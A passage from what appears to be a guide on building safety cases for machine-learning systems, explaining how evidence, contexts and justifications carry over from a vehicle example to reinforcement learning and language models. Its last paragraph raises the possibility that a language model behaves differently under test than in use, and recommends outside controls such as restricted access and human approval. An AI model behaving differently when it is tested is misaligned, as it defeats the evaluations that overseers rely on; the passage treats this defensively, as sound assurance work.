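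Different types of evidence can still share a weakness. In the vehicle example, model checking gave nearly the same success rate as the trials, but its probabilities came from 5,000 trials in the same simulator. The agreement is some evidence that the arithmetic is correct, but little evidence of how a real vehicle would behave.

### What survives unchanged

Several parts of the argument apply unchanged to both kinds of model. G4.1 still needs both its testing and development branches. The team still has to set its limits before the test, count independent cases, report how many candidates it tried and leave the final check to people whose tests the developers haven't seen. The Clopper–Pearson bound works for missions and graded answers as it does for pedestrians, as long as the cases are independent and the grading is right.

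The contexts need more detail. For reinforcement learning, C4.3 specifies a plan for generating trials instead of a set of images. For a language model, C4.1 has to include the provider's model version, the standing instructions, the tools and any filters, because each can change its answers.

Justification J4.1 changes most. For a language model, its claim about correct labels has to cover the graders, and its claim about held-out data has to cover training data that the team may never have seen. J4.1 also needs a seventh claim, that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. If the team can't support that claim, it should limit G4.2 to behaviour under test conditions and, for the rest of the safety case, rely on controls outside the model, such as restricted access and human approval.
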